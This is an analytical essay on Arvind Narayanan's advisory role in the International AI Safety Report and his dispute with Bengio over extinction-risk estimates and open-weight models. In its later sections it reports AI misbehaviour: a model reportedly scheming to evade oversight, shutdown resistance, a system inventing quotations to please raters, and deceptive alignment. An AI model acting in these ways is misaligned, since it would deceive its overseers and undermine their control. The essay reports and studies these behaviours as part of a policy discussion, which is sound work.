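# Arvind Narayanan's role in the International AI Safety Report

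## The report and the job of a senior adviser

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of research on what the most advanced AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how to limit that harm. About thirty governments back it, along with the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, has been one of its senior advisers since the first edition in 2024. Narayanan doubts forecasts that AI will wipe out humanity, while Bengio is among the best-known scientists who take that possibility seriously.

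The report deals with general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) gives the ChatGPT app as an example and contrasts it with "narrow" AI built for one job, such as playing chess. General-purpose AI is a much less demanding category than artificial general intelligence, a possible future system that would match or beat people at nearly all mental work. One of the risks the report reviews is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it. Many people who fear the worst from AI have this scenario in mind when they speak of existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

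### Origin and editions

The project began at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The countries present agreed, with the EU and the UN, to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI, and the UK commissioned Bengio to produce it. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio names the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, as the inspiration. The two work in fairly similar ways. In both, governments nominate experts, and the writers sum up existing studies instead of running new ones and recommend no policies.

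The organisers planned to publish the first report in two versions during 2024. The interim version, the work of 75 experts over about six months, was ready for the Seoul summit that May. The full version was slightly late, and its writers stopped work on 5 December 2024. In *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety*, Mila (2025), the Montréal research institute that Bengio founded, announced its release on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. By then the report had 96 contributors.

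In *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), the chair's office said that shorter "Key Updates" were added between editions because a yearly report seemed too slow for the field. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), subtitled "First Key Update", came out on 15 October 2025 and covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) followed on 25 November and covered safeguards and risk management. The second full report came out in February 2026, in time for a summit in India. It involved more than 100 experts and focused more narrowly on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

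### Who does what

The working rules for the first report are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short set of principles and procedures from February 2024. The chair has ultimate responsibility for the report and makes the final decision on its scope, writers, content and wording. The chair also appoints the writing group, which drafts the report. The participating governments and international bodies nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel. The panel meets at least twice while a report is in preparation, comments on drafts and advises the chair. A secretariat at the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) works with staff at Mila to run the process, collect the panel's comments and coordinate the resulting edits.

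The rules on senior advisers are brief. The chair appoints them to give "direction, advice, and support to the writing group", and they share credit for the report under their own names. Senior advisers therefore help the people who draft the text, whereas panel members advise the chair as nominated representatives of countries or international bodies. The rules formally covered only the two versions of the first report. When the UK government (2025) published the full version, it confirmed that the people who produced it had followed the rules.

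The 2026 edition of the report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes its review procedure. Outside specialists read early drafts of the sections. The team then sends a consolidated draft to the panel, the senior advisers and reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers and the chair consider their feedback and use it "where appropriate".

Senior advisers therefore comment on the report. Neither account mentions them drafting sections or having to approve the report before publication. "Direction" suggests that advisers to the first report could have steered the writers before a full draft existed, while the 2026 account describes them reading a text that others have already assembled. It is unclear whether the practice changed or only the description of it.

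Any one adviser's comments probably carried less weight in 2026 than in early 2024. For the interim report, Bengio explains in a closing note, the team took input only from the panel, the writing group, the senior advisers and some specialists who helped with particular sections. It kept companies out to avoid conflicts of interest. An adviser was then one of a few dozen contributors. By 2026 the reviewers included some thirty civil society organisations, about seventy people thanked as informal reviewers, and 18 companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which the report discusses.

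Under the 2024 rules, panel members who still disagreed with the near-final text could have their objections printed in the report, but senior advisers could not. Only Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, used this option in the interim version. Seoighe objected that the general tone was "excessively negative" and might leave policymakers thinking that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and asked for more on human rights assessments and on the effects of AI on education and democracy. A senior adviser's objection to the tone would have gone to the writers in private, and readers would never have learned of it.

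All of this fits the disclaimer at the front of the interim report, which states that the text does not represent the views of the chair, the governments involved or "any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups", and that the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. The full report of January 2025 carries the same wording. By the Second Key Update the organisers had softened it to say that the text "does not necessarily represent" anyone's views. This seems more realistic, since some contributors may agree with the whole text, while the older wording, taken literally, meant that it represented nobody's views, not even Bengio's. Under either version, it would be a mistake to quote a sentence from the report as Narayanan's opinion.

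The contributors speak together only in the introductory pages of the full report, *International AI Safety Report*, where Bengio (2025) writes on behalf of "the experts contributing". They "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" about capabilities, risks and remedies, but call the report essential for improving their collective understanding. The interim version has a nearly identical passage. This is the closest thing to a joint statement with Narayanan's name behind it, and it commits him only to the view that the exercise is worthwhile and that the contributors still disagree.

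### Narayanan and the other advisers

Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton and directs its Center for Information Technology Policy, which studies how digital technology affects society. He and Sayash Kapoor, then a doctoral student at the center, wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about the risks of AI and the hype around it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the two argue that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and they expect AI's effects to spread over decades, as electricity's did.

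All five publications (the interim report, the full report, both Key Updates and the second report) list Narayanan as a senior adviser, never as a writer or a member of the government-nominated panel. The second report also lists Daniel Privitera and Sören Mindermann, who helped to plan it during 2025, as "Advisers to the Chair", which is a separate post.

The 2024 rules called for experts "across a breadth of views", and the lists suggest that Bengio took this seriously. The 26 advisers to the interim report included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who has warned for years that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves, and Paul Christiano, a researcher on how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, who left for a post at the US AI Safety Institute. David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British government research funder, was also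 an adviser. Others had quite different concerns, including Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas of the International Monetary Fund and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament now at Stanford. Edward Felten, a Princeton colleague of Narayanan's, also advised on the report.

The full report listed 32 advisers. Christiano was no longer among them, and the seven newcomers included two 2024 Nobel laureates, Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, is known for expecting much smaller economic gains from AI than its promoters do. The second report listed 24 advisers, still including Hinton and Acemoglu but no longer Dalrymple or Felten. Sixteen people advised on all three reports, including Narayanan and Russell.

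Bengio said he wanted a group with "a wide diversity of views and backgrounds", and Narayanan, as a prominent sceptic about AI extinction risk, was an obvious choice. Bengio has not publicly said why he picked Narayanan in particular.

### What is public about his part

No public remark by Narayanan about the report has come to light, although a passing comment on social media would be easy to miss. He was discussing AI risk publicly at the time. On 11 November 2024, less than four weeks before the writing of the full report ended, Undark's podcast *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024) brought him together with Daniel Kokotajlo, a former forecaster at OpenAI, because the two disagreed on that question. His arguments there and in his essays are evidence of his views on AI, not of his opinion of the report.

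Even his own university did not say what Narayanan contributed. *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* (Ali, 2025) lists Narayanan, Felten and Kapoor as contributors but quotes only Kapoor. This makes sense because Kapoor belonged to the writing group and had led a section on AI models that anyone can download, so he had a definite piece of work to discuss. Other writers' institutions have also described their work. The MIT Media Lab's *International AI Safety Report*, for instance, credits its researcher Tobin South with leading the sections on privacy. Nobody has published an equivalent account for the senior advisers. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, which lets outsiders trace a change to the person who asked for it, but no such file has appeared for the AI report.

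The listing does show that Bengio wanted Narayanan's advice, and that Narayanan agreed to give it and to share the credit publicly. He could comment on drafts, and he stayed for five publications over 21 months, during which several other advisers left. This suggests that he found the project worth supporting, though people also stay on advisory boards for other reasons, including to argue with the other members.

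The report lists its senior advisers alphabetically, so the listing doesn't show how much Narayanan contributed or whether the writers accepted any of his suggestions. It also doesn't show whether he agrees with any particular finding.

Passages in the report that resemble Narayanan's published arguments are weak evidence of his influence. Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil* and the normal technology essay with him, joined the writing group for both the 2025 and the 2026 reports, and is the simpler explanation for any resemblance in those editions. The interim report is the only edition in which Narayanan advised and Kapoor did not write. A resemblance there would be slightly stronger evidence, but Felten was also an adviser, and the writers could have taken the same point from the published literature they had been asked to summarise.

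## 2024: the interim report and the dispute over extinction probabilities

### Uncertainty in the interim report

The people who worked on the interim report disagreed about how fast AI would improve and how dangerous it would become, and the report mostly sets out the competing positions without choosing between them. It says that experts variously think general-purpose AI could advance "slowly, rapidly, or extremely rapidly", and it explains why they disagree. AI companies had improved their models mainly by scaling, which means training them with more computing power and more data. Some researchers thought that further scaling, perhaps with a few new ideas, could produce systems that match people at most mental work. Others thought that current systems lacked causal reasoning and common sense, that scaling alone would not supply them, and that progress therefore depended on conceptual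 breakthroughs, which are rare and could take many years.

The interim report found broad agreement that the AI systems of early 2024 were too limited to pose a significant risk of loss of control. Experts disagreed about later systems. Some considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it improbable but severe enough to deserve attention. The evidence was thin. Mathematical models suggested that many AI agents, if they were good enough at planning, would resist being switched off because staying on would help them reach their goals. But most of these models assumed a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers have considerable influence over their systems' goals. The report also notes that a permanent loss of control over some AI systems need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet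 to collapse.

The interim report gives no probability of extinction in its summary, its section on loss of control or its conclusion, although figures were available. It cites *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues that asked researchers for such a probability, but only as evidence that some researchers now expect advanced AI sooner. The writers explain the omission by saying that researchers have not agreed on how to judge the likelihood of loss of control, and that scientists' opinions cannot replace research.

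The chapter on risk management makes a similar point. Regulators can set numerical limits on risk in nuclear power because engineers have models that calculate it, but Bengio and his co-authors consider the methods for general-purpose AI "too nascent for good quantitative analysis of risk". They add that estimates too uncertain to rely on may still help with high-stakes decisions, for instance by forcing people to state their assumptions.

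The interim report does cite Narayanan's published work, but on other subjects. Its section on disinformation cites a 2023 paper by him and Kapoor for the argument that people who want to mislead the public have more trouble distributing fake content than producing it. The report introduces this as something "some experts have argued". It is one of the few points in the text that can be traced to Narayanan, though as a cited author rather than an adviser. He and Kapoor wrote about extinction in a July 2024 essay, published two months after the interim report, but the essay does not mention the report.

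### The case against extinction probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments relying on forecasts of extinction from AI, but not to people making the forecasts or companies using them. Their reason is partly political, since a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and a number with no method behind it doesn't provide one. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would harm the many people and companies that benefit from such models. They also argue that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right, and that none works for AI extinction.

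Insurers use induction, or reasoning from past cases. They estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, called the reference class. Choosing a reference class always takes some judgement, and the essay describes a spectrum of difficulty. Coin tosses are at the easy end. Estimates for car accidents might vary by about 20% depending on the data, which is good enough for an insurer. Political events are harder, but Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, argues that even Greece leaving the euro could be compared with other withdrawals from international agreements. Extinction caused by AI is much harder still. People have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether superintelligent AI is possible or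 whether people would lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know.

A forecaster could instead deduce the probability from a theory of how the event comes about. This works reasonably well for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests, with some physics, indicate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of future AI technology or of how governments will respond to it. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. According to the essay, their assumptions are far shakier than those about asteroids. Their estimates also provide no information about loss of control.

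That leaves subjective probability, meaning the forecaster's own judgement. The essay's main evidence here is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events such as elections, spent months trying to persuade one another. They gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

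| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The medians differ by a factor of about eight. The experts' upper quartile is at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile, and the organisers reported that few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' reasons. Hardly any participants used a quantitative model of what would happen once powerful AI existed. In one scenario, AI cooled the planet so that computers would run faster, and killed everyone by accident. In another, AI went to space for resources and left people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to this sort of speculation, but they doubt that experts are any better at it than other people.

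This is the most convincing part of the essay. If well-informed people argue for months and their estimates still differ by more than a factor of 100, a government has little reason to base policy on any one of them. The disagreement is weaker evidence that the risk is low, because the superforecasters' numbers are guesses too, although Narayanan and Kapoor would trust them over the experts' if they had to choose.

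### Why a good track record is not enough

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why a government would still fail if it relied on the forecasters with the best track records. Skill at predicting elections does not show skill at predicting human extinction from AI, just as it would not make someone an authority on alien landings. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction afterwards. Their most original objection is mathematical and concerns rare events in general.

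Suppose two forecasters, F and G, each predict many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so it gives a one-in-a-million event a probability of 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. The essay calculates how many forecasts it would take before F had a 95% chance of outscoring G.

G's minimum is ε = 0.01. F and G give different forecasts only when the true probability is below ε, which is the case for a fraction ε of all events. Forecasters commonly use one of two scoring rules. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, and the Brier score depends on the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. On events with a true probability below ε, F's expected advantage is roughly of size ε under the logarithmic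 score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, it shrinks to about ε² (one part in ten thousand) under the logarithmic score and ε³ (one part in a million) under the Brier score.

Chance can easily hide differences this small. The variance of a single score is about 0.1 under either rule, so the average of N scores typically differs from its expected value by about √(0.1/N). F's advantage is visible only when this error is much smaller than the advantage. That takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts for the logarithmic score, or a hundred million when ε = 0.01, and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, or a trillion.

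Nobody will ever make that many forecasts, so a person could greatly exaggerate the probability of rare catastrophes and it would barely affect an excellent record on everyday questions. The logarithmic score also penalizes underestimates severely. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of zero receives an infinite penalty if it happens, so it is safer to guess high.

The huge totals depend on F and G predicting different events, as the essay assumes. If they answered the same questions, they would get identical scores on 99% of them, and most of the luck would cancel out. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule, and only the thousand or so long shots among them would matter. The essay's claim that this kind of error is "simply empirically undetectable" is too strong, because a big enough collection of long-shot questions would reveal G's error. But these questions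 would have to be about things other than AI extinction, and it would remain unclear whether skill at them carries over to predicting extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Averaging forecasts doesn't correct this if most forecasters lean the same way. They also note that scoring rules reward an uncertain forecaster for reporting the mean of the values they consider possible, which a few high values can pull far above the median. This argument is less persuasive, because the mean is the right number for a government weighing expected costs.

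They care about the size of the error because a government might act on the number. Even a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills billions could seem to justify stopping AI development altogether, because the expected harm is so large. The case for stopping is much weaker if the chance is 0.01%, and according to the essay, nobody can tell which figure is closer to the truth.

### Christiano's estimates

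Paul Christiano, who advised on the interim report alongside Narayanan, had published estimates of this kind in April 2023. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces the main ones. Christiano put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15 percentage points for takeover by systems that humans build and 7 for takeover by smarter systems that those systems build.

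A takeover need not kill everyone, and Christiano gave separate figures for other outcomes within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He put the probability that most people die at 20%, including 11 percentage points from takeover, and the probability that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future in some way at 46%. None of these figures is directly comparable with the tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100, but Christiano was clearly much more worried than the superforecasters.

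Christiano called his numbers best guesses, told readers to treat them as having "0.5 significant figures", and said that he might answer 33% one day and 66% another. He advised against deferring even to the 15%, the only figure that had much to do with his day job. Narayanan and Kapoor would describe the numbers in much the same way, but they disagree with him about what to do when the evidence is this poor, and think that policymakers are better off with no number. Christiano had little sympathy for people who were confident either that the problem was real and hard or that it wasn't, so he settled on a number in between.

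A reader's comment under the essay raised another problem with his estimates. A government needs to know how much a policy would reduce the risk, which can't be worked out from a single overall probability. Christiano thought the 15% would be more like 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent a takeover, but conceded that "no effort" was hard to define. The reader explained that companies work on making AI do what people want simply because it makes for a better product, so there is no obvious baseline without safety work. Climate scientists have an easier time because they can at least describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions.

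### Bengio's reply to sceptics

Also in July 2024, Bengio answered a range of sceptical arguments in a blog post, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He was chairing the report at the time but was giving his own opinions. The post does not mention Narayanan and Kapoor, but two of its replies deal with objections that they also raise.

One concerns Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of infinite loss should determine what people do. Narayanan and Kapoor think that some of the concern about extinction rests on this kind of reasoning. Bengio replies that the probabilities are not tiny, citing a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm. He adds that losses don't have to be infinite to be unacceptable. His first point relies on the kind of estimate that the essay rejects. Narayanan and Kapoor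 criticise the surveys run by AI Impacts, the group behind that survey, because the researchers who choose to respond may not be typical.

Bengio's other reply is to people who dismiss existential risk because nobody can quantify it reliably. He concedes that nobody has a quantitative model of the risk and that expert polls are not enough on their own to drive policy, though he trusts them "to some extent", much as he would trust the average long-term forecast of economists. His main argument, which doesn't rely on numbers, is that superintelligent AI is plausible, that it could acquire dangerous goals in several ways (the simplest being that a person gives it some), and that nobody knows how to guarantee control over it. He concludes that governments should invest in understanding and reducing the risk soon, because laws and treaties take years and superintelligent AI may arrive sooner.

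Criticizing probability estimates does not weaken this argument. To answer it, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that one of its steps is wrong, or that the measures Bengio wants would do more harm than good. They attempt neither at any length in their 2024 essay.

### Whether uncertainty cuts both ways

Another reader made probably the best objection to the essay, which was that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small. The reader cited the essay's claim that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk) and asked how its authors could know this. The reader agreed that policies should be helpful if the risk turns out to be negligible, but argued that they should also be helpful if it turns out to be high.

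Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in their essay. They accept that forecasters may have reasons to underestimate the risk as well as to overestimate it, but they deliberately set aside the reasons to underestimate it because they think the burden of evidence is asymmetric. In their view, people who use high estimates to argue for limits on freedom must defend those estimates. Low estimates would need the same scrutiny if anyone used them to argue for such limits.

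They also think governments should act. They want policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do good "even if the risk is negligible", and they want policymaking to respond faster to new evidence. They left examples for later and eventually developed the idea into a case for resilience, which means preparing society to limit the harm when something goes wrong.

This answers the objection only in part. The asymmetric burden is a principle about when a government may restrict people, and many readers will find it reasonable. But it can't establish the factual claim that restrictions would make extinction more likely, and the essay defers its argument for that claim to a future instalment. The test for good policies also has a gap. A measure that is worth having if the risk is negligible might be badly inadequate if the risk is 10%, and the essay does not say what a government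 should do if the only adequate measures are restrictive.

Bengio puts the burden of proof on those who dismiss the risk. Because the stakes are so high, he wants "very strong evidence before concluding there is nothing to worry about". Both sides accept that the evidence is poor and that polls of experts can't settle the matter, so the dispute is largely about who has to prove their case.

### How the essay compares with the interim report

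The essay and the interim report assess the state of the evidence similarly. Neither gives a probability of extinction, and both treat the methods for calculating one as inadequate. This similarity doesn't imply that either influenced the other, since anyone looking for a reliable method in 2024 would have had trouble finding one.

Bengio and the writing group say that expert opinion can offer some guidance where research is lacking, and they report the range of views on loss of control without ranking them. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI experts have any special insight into extinction and see no reason to defer to the AI safety community, whose typical position they consider alarmist. They would also give shaky estimates less weight than the writing group does. They praise the 2022 tournament for publishing its participants' reasoning, but want policymakers to ignore surveys that simply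 combine researchers' guesses.

The interim report's conclusion also appeals to the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious possible harm can justify action before the evidence is complete. In practice, this is closer to the essay's position than it sounds. The report uses the principle to argue that there is an urgent need to build consensus and to put resources into "understanding and addressing these risks". It recommends no restrictions, because it does not recommend policies at all. Narayanan and Kapoor could probably support more research by their own test, since much of it would be useful even if the risk of extinction were negligible. They would object if a government used the same principle to justify slowing AI development or banning the open release of models.

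## 2025: the full report, open models and the normal technology essay

### Open-weight models and marginal risk

The full report of January 2025 added a section on open-weight models, AI models whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The section is the part of the report closest to Narayanan's published work, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor led it.

Nobody can reverse an open release, because the developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can still fix a fault or block an abusive user. Even Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of 2024, fits on a USB stick. Users can also remove an open model's safeguards with some further training. But open-weight models give universities and small companies something to study and adapt, for example to a minority language. Most of them could not pay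 to train a model like Google's Gemini, for which Bengio and the writing group cite an estimated computing cost of $191 million. Outside researchers can also find flaws in an open model that its developer missed.

The section recommends judging open models by their marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing technology such as web search. According to the full report, a "high-level consensus" for this approach had emerged since the interim version.

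Kapoor explained the idea to Ali with an example. In 2023, he said, a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology showed that malicious people could use a language model to create a bioweapon, but all the information involved was also on Wikipedia. He was apparently referring to the exercise in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023). Three groups of three or four people with no scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might obtain a pathogen likely to cause a pandemic. The organisers found the results worrying enough to publish, but called the exercise qualitative and not a rigorous experiment. A test of marginal risk needs a comparison group that has only the internet, but every group had chatbots as well as search engines, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots had added.

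Other researchers did run such tests. The full report describes early studies in which people with internet access and a 2023 chatbot found information on biological weapons about as often as people with internet access alone. Results changed as models improved. By the end of 2024, an AI system sometimes produced better plans for making such weapons than experts with internet access did, and one company raised its rating of the biological risk from its best model from "low" to "medium". Kapoor's example is a fair criticism of the 2023 exercise, but it is not good evidence about later models.

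Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had already worked out the concept in detail. Narayanan is the last of the paper's 25 authors. They adapted a method from computer security to list six things that an analyst should establish about any kind of misuse, and applied it to two cases:

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Fake sexual images of real people |
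|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, from individuals to states, look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances or public figures |
| Risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | Photoshop and face-swapping software already exist |
| Existing defences | Layers of security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms remove images, but the software is widespread |
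| Evidence of added risk | No known successful use of open models | Vast numbers of images, some from models tuned to depict one person |
| Ease of new defences | Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first | Difficult, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing models that are already out |

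They concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and a considerable amount in the second. They made these judgements in February 2024, and the first is now more dated. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues found growing evidence that attackers were using AI in real cyberattacks, though not specifically open models.

Kapoor and his co-authors also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six of the studies. They stressed that this did not make the studies wrong, but that the studies were not enough on their own to show that open models added risk. Elizabeth Seger, who led one of those six studies, later joined Kapoor in the report's writing group, so people with quite different starting points worked on the 2025 text.

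The full report adds a caveat about gradual change, which it calls the "boiling frog" problem. If each new model raised a risk by 5% over its predecessor's level, about fifteen releases would double it, yet each release would look harmless compared with the last. Before they start measuring increments, regulators therefore need to decide how much total risk they will tolerate. The report also found that most research did not measure marginal risk at all. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reported that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing tools.

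This has little bearing on the risk of extinction. Kapoor and colleagues explicitly set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios" in a footnote. They also acknowledge that their method can't deal with risks nobody has thought of, or weigh a model's risks against its benefits. A government could accept their whole argument about marginal risk and still agree with Bengio about loss of control.

### Citations of Narayanan's work

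Each of the three main reports cites a paper Narayanan co-wrote. The interim report cites the 2023 paper on disinformation. The full report lists the 2024 paper among its references on open-weight models, and the 2026 edition lists it again.

A citation shows that the writers found a published work useful, but it is not evidence of what Narayanan advised. The paper could have reached the writers in many other ways, since seven of its authors contributed to the full report. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Shayne Longpre were members of the writing group and already knew the paper. Narayanan, Alondra Nelson, Dawn Song and Percy Liang were senior advisers.

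### The evidence dilemma and loss of control

Researchers can measure marginal risk only when they have a model to test. Some of the most serious risks in the report come from systems that did not yet exist, which leaves policymakers with what Bengio and the writing group call the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early on weak evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if it waits for strong evidence, it may be too late to prevent the harm. As an example of how quickly a problem can grow, the writers cite cheating by students, which went from negligible to widespread within a year of capable chatbots appearing. They describe two ways that might ease the dilemma. Companies and governments can decide in advance which new evidence will trigger which precautions, or they can require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

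The full report treats loss of control as an especially difficult case of this dilemma. People could lose control passively, by handing important decisions to systems that are too fast or complex to supervise, or by trusting systems too much. Most of the discussion concerns active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. How likely that is depends on whether future systems will be able to undermine oversight and whether any would.

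Experts agreed that the systems of late 2024 were not capable enough to escape human control, though there were early signs of some relevant abilities. A research organisation that tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release reported that it could do simple "scheming", which means finding ways to reach a goal by evading oversight. The writers thought AI was unlikely to become capable of escaping control within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, which they could not rule out.

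Whether a capable system would try to escape control depends largely on what it learns in training. Developers can reward the wrong behaviour by accident. In one study, people with too little time rated an AI system's summaries, and the system learned to make them more convincing but less accurate, with invented quotations. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from correct feedback. Researchers trained one to collect a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the system went to the old location instead.

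The most worrying version is deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well only while someone can check. The writers compare it to a dog that learns to stay off the sofa only when its owner is home. They admit that the evidence, which at the time came mainly from artificial settings, had "not yet shed much light" on how likely it was in practice.

The full report's writers describe the disagreement among experts much as the interim report did, with assessments of loss of control ranging from implausible to likely. They name nobody and don't say how many experts hold each view. They add that the probability is "particularly contested" compared with other AI risks, and that researchers had described the path from loss of control to catastrophe only in general terms. The theory was still weak in October 2026, when *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose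 AI* (2026) called the available models of how the risk would arise "underdeveloped".

Two of Narayanan's fellow advisers, Geoffrey Hinton and Dawn Song, are publicly much more worried than he is. Both co-wrote *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023) with Bengio and others. The paper warns that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI, possibly leading to human extinction, and calls on companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. In December 2024 Hinton told the BBC that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within thirty years. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such estimates too unreliable for policy. Song has also worked with Narayanan, as a co-author of the 2024 paper on open models.

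In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that a machine with almost any fixed goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". He wants developers to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to defer to them. The full report quotes the line about coffee in its section on loss of control and credits it only to "one researcher". The report then points out that arguments of this type rely on an AI system having "goals", which nobody can yet observe directly in general-purpose models.

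### Risk in *AI as Normal Technology*

The Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in April 2025, less than three months after the full report. Their main argument about loss of control is that catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could determine whether it is. They define misalignment as AI acting against the intentions of its developer or user.

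They illustrate this with the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Its path was already set, and the 2% reflected only uncertainty in their measurements, which later observations resolved. A 10% forecast of nuclear war in the next decade is different because war depends mostly on events that have yet to happen, and further observation probably won't resolve the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same category as the asteroid.

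The comparison is helpful but imperfect. A speculative risk isn't necessarily small, and astronomers took YR4 seriously enough to keep tracking it. They also knew which measurements they needed and had years to make them. AI researchers have no comparable way to measure the risk from AI, which also depends partly on what developers choose to build. That dependence makes it more like the nuclear case than the essay suggests.

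Narayanan and Kapoor also give a more practical reason for doubting the danger. In one thought experiment, an AI system told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to make as many as possible. They reply that no organisation would give important decisions to a system that hadn't proved itself on smaller ones. If a robot was told to fetch paperclips quickly and it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

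Deceptive alignment is a harder case because the system would pass those early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one". They note that developers already test for it, that better AI also helps people detect it, and that the people checking a model can examine its internal workings. They concede that the usefulness of this last advantage depends on the system's design and on investment in the tools for doing so.

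They also want the main defences to be downstream of the model, where an attack or a malfunction would do its damage. In phishing, for example, a criminal uses a deceptive email to steal a password, but a model can't distinguish a criminal's request for a persuasive email from a marketer's. Refusing all such requests would block legitimate work, whereas spam filters, browser warnings and staff training protect against phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them. For biological weapons, they would concentrate on controlling access to dangerous materials and equipment. They expect the same kinds of defences to limit the harm that a misaligned system could do without a human attacker.

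### Resilience or nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend resilience, a policy of preparing society for shocks, which they had only hinted at in 2024. Most of the measures they list would be useful under almost any view of AI: funding research on risks, building technical expertise in government, protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report harmful incidents, and helping defenders adopt AI.

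They reject nonproliferation policies, which limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. They doubt that such policies can work for long, since the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and costs keep falling. They also think nonproliferation would be dangerous. If thousands of applications relied on a few models, a single flaw would affect them all, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. A country that relied on nonproliferation would also be badly prepared if someone stole a model's weights.

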